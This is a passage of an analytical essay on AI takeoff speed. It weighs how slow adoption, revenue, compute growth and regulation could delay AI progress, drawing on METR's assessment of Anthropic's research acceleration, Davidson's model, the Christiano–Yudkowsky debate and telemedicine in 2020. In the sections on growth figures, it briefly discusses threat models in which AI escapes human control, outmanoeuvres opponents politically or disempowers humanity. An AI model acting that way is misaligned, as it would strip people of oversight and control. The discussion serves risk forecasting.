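The contribution from the rest of the economy looks small. In the model, each extra percentage point of economic growth adds a point to the growth of training budgets. Effective compute has to grow about 2.15-fold a year to close the 10,000-fold gap in 12 years. If deployment in the wider economy raised economic growth from 3 to 7 percent, effective compute would grow about 2.24-fold a year, and takeoff would last 11.4 years instead of 12. Economic growth could go well above 7 percent late in takeoff, but by then it would have little time to shorten it.

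Both versions of the calculation assume that investors raise their spending as AI's potential becomes clear. Davidson notes that the money could come from AI companies' revenue or from investors impressed by demonstrations, but does not model either source in detail. If slow sales cut off the money, the delay could exceed seven years.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on how much AI speeds up research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's estimates of the current pace of improvement, compared with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025:

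| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with other developers' models included | 1.4 |

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. If so, Anthropic is moving twice as fast as before with AI's help and would be moving about 1.2 times as fast without it. METR is confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. The speed-up also happened while only about a quarter of American businesses used AI, so the research loop can evidently start without wide deployment.

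It is harder to judge how far the loop has progressed. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central estimate. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

Anthropic's public position in August was a little more cautious. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company described the speed-up from AI as large but less than twofold, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a much smaller factor for this year, between 1.15 and 1.3, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

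Code output gives a higher figure but is easier to misread. A July note from METR (2026) discusses an eightfold rise in the amount of code at Anthropic. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. Under a standard economic formula, each researcher's output would then rise by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If coding and other work had to go together in fixed proportions, output could at most double, and much of the extra code would be wasted. Thomas Kwa, who wrote the note, says others at METR disagree with its assumptions and conclusion. A commenter described testing more product ideas with AI but finding good ones about as often as before.

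Tests of the models themselves show the same unevenness. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures AI's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. On METR's largely software tasks, the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. But *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Poor judgement about what to study would limit how much AI can speed up research, but law firms and hospitals that refuse to buy AI don't cause that weakness.

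### How sales pay for chips

Incumbents have more influence over the money. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Revenue grew very fast despite reluctant incumbents because developers could sell to everyone else first.

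That may be getting harder. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent, and the company returned to an operating loss. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Competition or prices could explain two flat months as easily as reluctant customers could.

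Developers have meanwhile committed to spending money they have not yet earned. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the $895.4 billion excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in expected payments for computing. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year, so the $895 billion equals about 13 years of revenue. If it fell due evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe about $90 billion a year. One more quarter of 47 percent growth would bring revenue to about $100 billion a year. If revenue stayed flat, Anthropic would have to borrow or sell shares even if it spent all its revenue on these commitments.

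### How long slow sales delay a training run

Suppose a developer takes in $50 billion a year and can spend a fifth of its revenue on one training run. To afford a run that costs $40 billion, it needs revenue of $200 billion, four times what it has. If revenue grows by a fraction *g* each year, reaching that level takes log 4 / log(1 + *g*) years.

The developer can get the same result for less than $40 billion, though, because chips and algorithms improve while it waits. Davidson's estimates imply that the cost of a given amount of effective compute halves about every 15 months once investment picks up.

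| Yearly revenue growth | Years until the developer can spend $40 billion | Years until it can afford the same effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 50 percent | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| 25 percent | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| None | Never | 2.6 |

Slowing revenue growth from 100 to 25 percent a year delays the $40 billion run by more than four years, but it delays an equally capable model by only about eight months. The true delay would probably fall in between, since revenue also pays for some of the research that makes computing cheaper.

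Reluctant professions would have to be a large part of the market to slow growth that much. If they account for a fifth of what customers would otherwise spend, revenue is a fifth lower at every date. That postpones the $40 billion run by about four months if revenue doubles every year, and by a year if it grows 25 percent a year. Incumbents can therefore slow AI progress more once developers have sold to the most willing customers and revenue is growing more slowly.

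Investors can also pay before customers do. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in November, enough to cover two such runs. But people bought those shares because they expected large future revenue. They may fund a developer through a few years of slow adoption, but the developer would struggle to raise more money if they came to believe that hospitals, banks and law firms would never buy much.

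Slow sales could even help research for a short time, because chips that aren't serving customers can run experiments. Suppose a developer uses 60 percent of its chips for customers and 40 percent for research. If customers use half as much as expected, it can move the idle 30 percent to research and run three quarters more experiments. It would still owe the full amount for the chips, with less income to pay for them.

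### If computing power grows more slowly

A long shortage of money would slow the growth of computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model how this would affect AI's time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and algorithms improve only through experiments, which also need compute. Since computing power and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the horizon.

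They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows after about 2028. The model projects that AI will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80 percent of the time seven years later than the earlier trend suggested. The 80 percent milestone is delayed more because developers have to make more of the progress toward it after the slowdown.

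The 2025 forecast's dates now look too late. A month is about 167 working hours, or 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, AI would reach a one-month horizon in less than ten months, well before 2029. If the growth rate halved today, it would take about 19 months, a delay of roughly nine months instead of four years. This comparison is rough because METR's newer tasks are harder and differ from the ones behind the forecast. Even so, slow sales would have to take effect soon to make much difference to a milestone this close.

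The proportional rule is also uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of it on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use much the same algorithms. As compute increased, horizons lengthened at a fairly steady rate, but the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider the test decisive. Anthropic's recent speed-up is evidence against a strict rule, since METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. The speed-up could still fit the rule if the compute used for experiments grew faster than before.

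Counting researchers' work as well as experiments changes the result little. If human staff grows at the rate Whitfill and colleagues assume, halving compute growth still cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent. The result would change much more if AI alone could greatly increase the supply of research work.

### What developers learn from use

When a law firm partner corrects an AI's draft contract, the correction is an example of good legal judgement that a developer could use for training. Developers can't collect such examples from firms that don't use AI. Even enthusiastic customers may provide few, because business agreements often forbid developers from training on customers' data.

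Developers can pay experts to supply some of what they would otherwise learn from AI's use in practice. Hiring 1,000 lawyers for 2,000 hours each at $200 an hour would cost $400 million, or about 0.6 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. Those lawyers could write examples and grade AI's work, but they couldn't reproduce everything that happens in practice. For example, a flaw in a contract clause may be discovered only when the parties have a dispute three years later.

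This is a bigger problem in law than in programming. Newsroom America explains that developers have made fast progress in code and mathematics by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, but that this method works less well where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. Lawyers who keep AI out of their work could therefore slow its progress in law without much slowing its progress in AI research, where AI writes code and experiments return results quickly. The size of this effect is an open question, and Davidson's model doesn't include data.

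### Broad automation or software research

Forecasters disagree about whether AI research could keep accelerating without a growing supply of chips. Davidson and Daniel Eth argued in 2025 that it might, because once AI does the research, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, which find still better algorithms.

Whether this speeds up or fades depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times algorithms double in efficiency when the total research done so far doubles. If AI researchers are the only input to research, and their number rises in step with efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. Davidson's 2023 report gave a shaky estimate of 1.25 for *r*, which means each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the first ten take less than six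 years in total. With an *r* of 0.8 and the same first year, each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the last, and the first ten take almost 25 years.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett give the opposing case in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They consider runaway progress about as likely as not if only researchers' effort matters, but they think research also needs experiments, which need chips. They cite an estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between labour and machinery in American manufacturing, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is 0.7. (At 1 or above, plentiful labour could make up for any shortage of machinery.) If AI research had the same elasticity, and researchers and experiments mattered equally at the start, even unlimited AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could speed up research only about fivefold.

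Davidson's model also assumes that a shortage of computing power for experiments can slow software research. The disagreement is largely about how much it would do so, and Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody has a good estimate. Factories may be a poor guide, because a worker without a machine may produce nothing, while a researcher with fewer chips can plan smaller experiments or choose them more carefully.

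Erdil and Barnett also argue that most of AI's economic value will come from ordinary work. They attribute only about a fifth of the growth in American output per hour since 1988 to research and development, and estimate that total spending on labour is about 20 times spending on research labour. A developer that wants revenue should therefore sell AI that does office work before AI that does science. They expect AI to take over many ordinary jobs before it can do all of a researcher's work. For example, of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, they judge that only six need abstract reasoning alone. But AI researchers do much more of their work on a computer, so medical science is a weak comparison for AI research.

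If Erdil and Barnett are right, incumbents can slow AI progress by buying less AI, because those sales pay for chips. Faster chip production would also require chip factories and their suppliers to adopt AI. But those companies mostly sell goods rather than billable hours, so they have less reason than a law firm to resist a technology that saves time. A boycott by lawyers would hurt AI developers mainly by reducing their revenue.

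If Davidson and Eth are right, incumbents can slow AI research until laboratories have enough chips and good enough AI to automate it. After that, a law firm could still refuse to use AI on its contracts, but this would do little to slow the development of the next model. Developers would still benefit from broad sales but would not need them to progress rapidly.

Anthropic's findings count against one of Erdil and Barnett's arguments, that earlier automation of programming brought research only marginal gains. The findings don't show whether progress depends on growing computing power, because Anthropic's was still growing. Mowshowitz reads the assessment as finding no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A clearer test would be a year in which a laboratory's computing power barely grew. If its models kept improving at the same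 pace, incumbents could do little to slow AI research by withholding money.

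## Why growth figures may trail AI, and whether delay stores up sudden change

AI research at Anthropic sped up while only about a quarter of American businesses used AI, so national growth figures may be a poor guide to how capable AI has become. Yet one of the best-known definitions of a slow takeoff depends on those figures.

### A definition based on world output

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year. World output now grows by about 3 percent a year and doubles roughly every 23 years, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards. The test is meant to establish whether people would get a few years of obvious, dramatic change before even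 more dramatic change.

Past growth has usually sped up too gradually to fail Christiano's test, which would take a speed-up of about four times or more. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, world output took 223 years to double up to 1820, then 83 years up to 1870 and 33 years up to 1913, so each of the last two doublings was between two and three times as fast as the one before. The most plausible precedent found by the research group AI Impacts for a speed-up large enough to fail the test dates from around the beginning of farming, between 10,000 and 4,000 BC. Davidson's best guess is that AI will bring a couple of speed-ups of three or four times, but the report gives a chance of more than 20 percent that one will exceed eight times.

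Deployment lags can make an economy fail the test even if AI improves smoothly. The forum post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI may have little effect on total output until just before it dominates the economy. A reply, evidently by Christiano, considers AI that can perfectly replace people and triples its output every year. In the table, people produce 100 units in year 0, and their output grows by 3 percent a year. AI could also produce 100 units in year 0.

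| | Total output in year −4 | Year 0 | Year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use AI as it improves | 90 | 200 | 403 |
| Rules keep AI out until year 0 | 89 | 100 | 403 |

In the first case, output more than doubles over four years and then doubles in one, so the takeoff barely counts as slow. In the second, output quadruples in one year with hardly any warning, even though AI's abilities followed the same path. A constant lag would only postpone the first case.

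The reply raises Christiano's estimated chance of failing the test from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent, mostly in scenarios close to the boundary. It also gives reasons to expect a slower takeoff than in the example, mainly that people and AI will be more productive together than separately.

### What Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about

Christiano debated the definition in September 2021 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near its usual rate until AI was powerful enough to escape human control. He argued that rules and bureaucracy already hold the economy back more than a shortage of good ideas does. If researchers can design a vaccine in a day but need many months to get permission to sell it, an AI that designs one in an hour adds almost nothing. Flawless machine translation wouldn't remove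 legal barriers to trade or migration either.

Christiano replied that factories, solar panels, robots and mining equipment left plenty of room for growth, and he doubted that every country would block all of them. He expected AI to become useful in small steps, with annual investment, and probably revenue, reaching trillions of dollars before AI could transform the world suddenly.

This disagreement was only partly about deployment. Yudkowsky also thought that AI's abilities might jump, much as humans are far more capable than chimpanzees despite having similar brains. If he was right, output could fail the test even in an economy with no restrictions on AI.

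Programming has since provided a partial test, because nobody needs a licence to write code. Christiano suggested that revenue from AI coding tools might start below $10 million a year and then double annually, which would have brought it to about $320 million by 2026. These tools now earn billions, a larger jump than he sketched, and Yudkowsky had said sudden income was most likely in lightly regulated fields. But as Christiano expected, AI became commercially important well before it could do everything, and investment has reached hundreds of billions of dollars.

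Christiano also conceded that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused, or were unable, to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day became willing. So far, though, AI laboratories have been among the keenest users of AI.

### Danger before growth

Economic output may be a poor warning sign for people who worry about losing control of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that they should care about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. An AI might bring about that point by outmanoeuvring fairly few opponents. Speeding up the world economy could take longer, because it requires building new factories and competing with firms that have already paid for theirs.

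Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as a historical example. By 1700 European empires ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not pick up much until about 1850. The example shows that power can shift long before growth speeds up, but it doesn't show how likely that is with AI. Kokotajlo says the arguments aren't conclusive.

The test can also mislead in the other direction. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. It is clever enough to get its way politically but too expensive to transform the economy. Growth then rises gradually enough to pass Christiano's test, but only after the important struggle is over.

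Davidson's estimates raise a similar worry. At the start of capability takeoff, AI *could* add about $10 trillion a year to world output. By the end, according to the summary published by Open Philanthropy, it could very likely disempower humanity. If capability takeoff lasts three years but firms need four to get the first $10 trillion of benefit, dangerous AI would arrive a year before that benefit did. Growth figures can therefore give little or no warning of the danger.

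Someone planning unemployment insurance can still sensibly watch output and employment, because they measure the change that matters for that purpose, even if they show little about what is happening in AI labs.

### The case for decades of gradual change

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on a 2025 essay he wrote with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". The two also call electricity a normal technology, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They separate four stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can go: inventing a method, turning it into a product, early adoption, and the slower changes to organisations and laws that follow.

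Narayanan's talk illustrates this with a survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The survey dates from 2024 and is a poor guide to today's level of use, but the gap between how many people used AI and how much of their working time they used it for is the gap between adoption and deployment.

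They also argue that slow deployment slows invention, because developers need experience from real use to improve AI. *Lab vs. Life*, a detailed review of the essay, compares Waymo's driverless cars, which took many years of road trials, with AlphaZero, which learned superhuman chess within hours by playing itself. The strength of this effect depends largely on which of the two most work resembles. METR's findings suggest that AI research is already closer to chess than the essay implied, at least for well-specified tasks. Medicine still looks more like driving. The review describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

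In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without doubting that AI will become very capable. He guesses that AI will raise annual growth by half a percentage point. If growth would otherwise be 2 percent, the economy would be about 16 percent larger after 30 years than without AI.

One of Cowen's reasons is that inefficient industries come to make up more of the economy as others improve. Suppose half of all workers are in industries open to AI and half in industries closed to it, and customers always want equal amounts of the two kinds of output. If AI makes workers in the open industries ten times as productive, those industries need far fewer people. Workers move until 91 percent are in the closed industries, and total output rises by only 82 percent. Even if AI made workers in the open industries infinitely productive,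 total output could at most double.

Cowen adds that people become the bottleneck. Even if AI finds promising drugs ten times as fast, patients still have to wait for regulators. He also points out that American growth has stayed close to 2 percent through centuries of technological change, though he doesn't claim to know why.

### Would the limits survive much better AI?

Better AI should be more reliable and cheaper to set up, but legislatures and licensing boards would still have to approve it. Other limits are physical. A trial that has to measure five-year survival takes five years, however clever its designer is, unless researchers find an earlier sign that predicts survival.

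Narayanan and Kapoor avoid part of this problem by doubting that AI will greatly surpass people at most work. For example, they expect it to forecast elections only slightly better than trained teams, because chance limits how accurate any forecast can be. They also expect people to keep supervising AI, partly because poorly controlled systems would be bad for business. *Lab vs. Life* describes continued supervision as a choice as well as a prediction. That choice may be expensive for a firm whose rivals have stopped checking every document.

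Later in 2025 the two published a statement with Kokotajlo and others. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it became broadly as capable as people, and that such AI would not be normal if it were developed and deployed soon. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how soon it will arrive and whether institutions would let it be used quickly.

Cowen's argument depends on bottlenecks outside the technology, so the arrival of very capable AI would weaken it less. But the argument still allows for sudden change, because if closed industries are holding back the whole economy, opening them will have a large effect.

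### When delay stores up change

Suppose the closed half of the industries in the earlier example consists of ten equal industries, and AI could make each of them ten times as productive. The table compares total output, relative to the economy before AI, if one industry opens each year and if all ten open in the tenth year.

| Year | One industry opens each year | All ten open in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
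| 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the industries open separately, growth rises from 9 percent in the first year to 45 percent in the last. The last industries have the largest effect because they are holding back all the others. This is a sharp acceleration, but output never doubles in a single year. If the industries open together, output stays flat for nine years and then rises 5.5-fold in one. The example exaggerates, since real customers can buy more of whatever gets cheaper and workers take time to change jobs.

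A long delay leads to sudden change only if many barriers fall together. A change in the law could do that, depending on who makes it. Each American state licenses its own doctors and lawyers, and Utah grants its waivers one company at a time, which spreads change out. A federal decision that Medicare will pay for AI consultations would reach every state at once.

A recession could also affect many firms at once. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that American losses of routine jobs since the 1980s were concentrated around recessions. Clients with shrinking budgets would have more reason to leave a law firm that bills by the hour. But the firm would find it harder to resell any hours AI saved, so it might become more reluctant to adopt AI.

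A much stronger model is the most general trigger for sudden change, because customers everywhere get it within days. ChatGPT Enterprise use jumped among old and new customers at the same time in early 2026, which may be a small example. But a stronger model would not remove the delay in an industry that is waiting for permission to use AI.

Even when the same event prompts many firms to adopt AI, the effect is gradual if they then need years to reorganise, or if there are too few chips to serve them all. Change can be abrupt only if most of the preparation is already done or unnecessary.

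### Telemedicine in 2020

Remote medical appointments met these conditions in 2020. Doctors and patients had long owned phones and computers good enough for many consultations, but Medicare generally paid for a video visit only if the patient lived in a rural area and took the call at a clinic or another approved site. In March 2020 the US government let patients take the call from home and paid doctors the same as for an in-person visit.

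Remote visits made up 0.1 percent of primary care visits in traditional Medicare in February 2020 and 43.5 percent in April, according to the US Department of Health and Human Services. Remote Medicare visits of all kinds rose from about 840,000 in 2019 to 52.7 million in 2020. The share of Medicare patients who had a remote visit then fell from nearly half in the second quarter of 2020 to about one in eight in the last quarter of 2023.

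The rule change was necessary for much of this growth but doesn't explain all of it. Patients were afraid of infection, and doctors paid per visit were losing income. Video might have competed with office visits, but it had become the best way to replace them. Its use later declined even though Congress kept the relaxed Medicare rules as the emergency faded, which suggests that many people had used video mainly because they couldn't safely go to a clinic.

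Telemedicine also shows that rapid deployment needn't produce rapid growth. A 20-minute video call still takes 20 minutes of a doctor's time. AI that renewed prescriptions without a doctor's review could raise output more, but regulators would have more reason to allow it in stages, as Utah has done.

### Fast AI and ordinary growth in the same forecast

Economists seem to expect AI's abilities and economic growth to diverge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with excellent forecasting records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Its questions covered AI progress and the economy separately.

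On average, the economists gave a 47 percent chance that AI in 2030 would best match a "moderate" scenario, in which AI does five-day coding tasks and runs research laboratories with some supervision. They gave a 14 percent chance to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI is as good as a very capable chief executive and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people.

| Economists' median forecast for the United States | Given their own view of AI progress | If progress is rapid |
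|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth | 2.5 percent | 3.5 percent |
| Size of the economy in 2050 | $43.7 trillion | $54.7 trillion |

Many economists attributed their forecasts to slow diffusion, shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and political instability. But slow diffusion can't fully explain their forecasts for the rapid scenario. By 2050 firms would have had 20 years to deploy AI that was already superhuman at many tasks, about as long as factories took to electrify once cheap power was widely available. Economists who still expect 3.5 percent growth must think that other bottlenecks will last, or that growth figures will miss much of the benefit.

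They were also very unsure, with an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent for growth in 2050 in the rapid scenario. Even at 7 percent, the economy would take about ten years to double, which is far slower than what Christiano calls a slow takeoff.

Sarma and colleagues report a larger gap in a survey of AI researchers, whose median dates were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They attribute part of the difference to economic deployment. But for full automation, respondents estimated when machines *could* do every job better and more cheaply, whether or not employers used them. The 69-year gap is therefore poor evidence about deployment lags, and better evidence that the wording of the questions affected the answers.

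### Signs that could come before growth

Growth figures can also rise before businesses put AI to use. Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) estimates that spending on AI added 0.4 percentage points to American output in 2025. Building a data centre raises output whether or not a law firm ever uses it. But if a free chatbot answers a question that someone would have paid a lawyer to answer, recorded output may fall even though the person is better off.

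More specific measures would give earlier and clearer information:

| What to measure | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks AI can finish outside programming | Growing capability in ordinary work | Test tasks are tidier than real ones |
| Share of AI research done by AI | A stronger research loop | Laboratories may not publish it, or may count extra code as progress |
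| Share of cases in which AI does a particular task | Deployment rather than adoption | Firms may define "does" differently |
| Price of malpractice cover for AI | Whether insurers trust its record | An insurer may charge too little to win business |
| Price gap between places that allow an AI service and places that don't | Change that a rule is holding back | The services may differ in quality |

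Sarma and colleagues suggest tying some of these to decisions in advance. For example, governments might revisit their plans once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or once it does more than half of AI research.

The price gap is the most direct sign of stored-up change. Nolla's acne service starts at $4.99 a month in Utah. Suppose a similar patient in another state still pays $100 for an appointment, even after the service has had a good safety record for several years. If each state can open its own market, the gap will probably close state by state. If a federal rule keeps prices high, one decision could close the gap almost everywhere within months.
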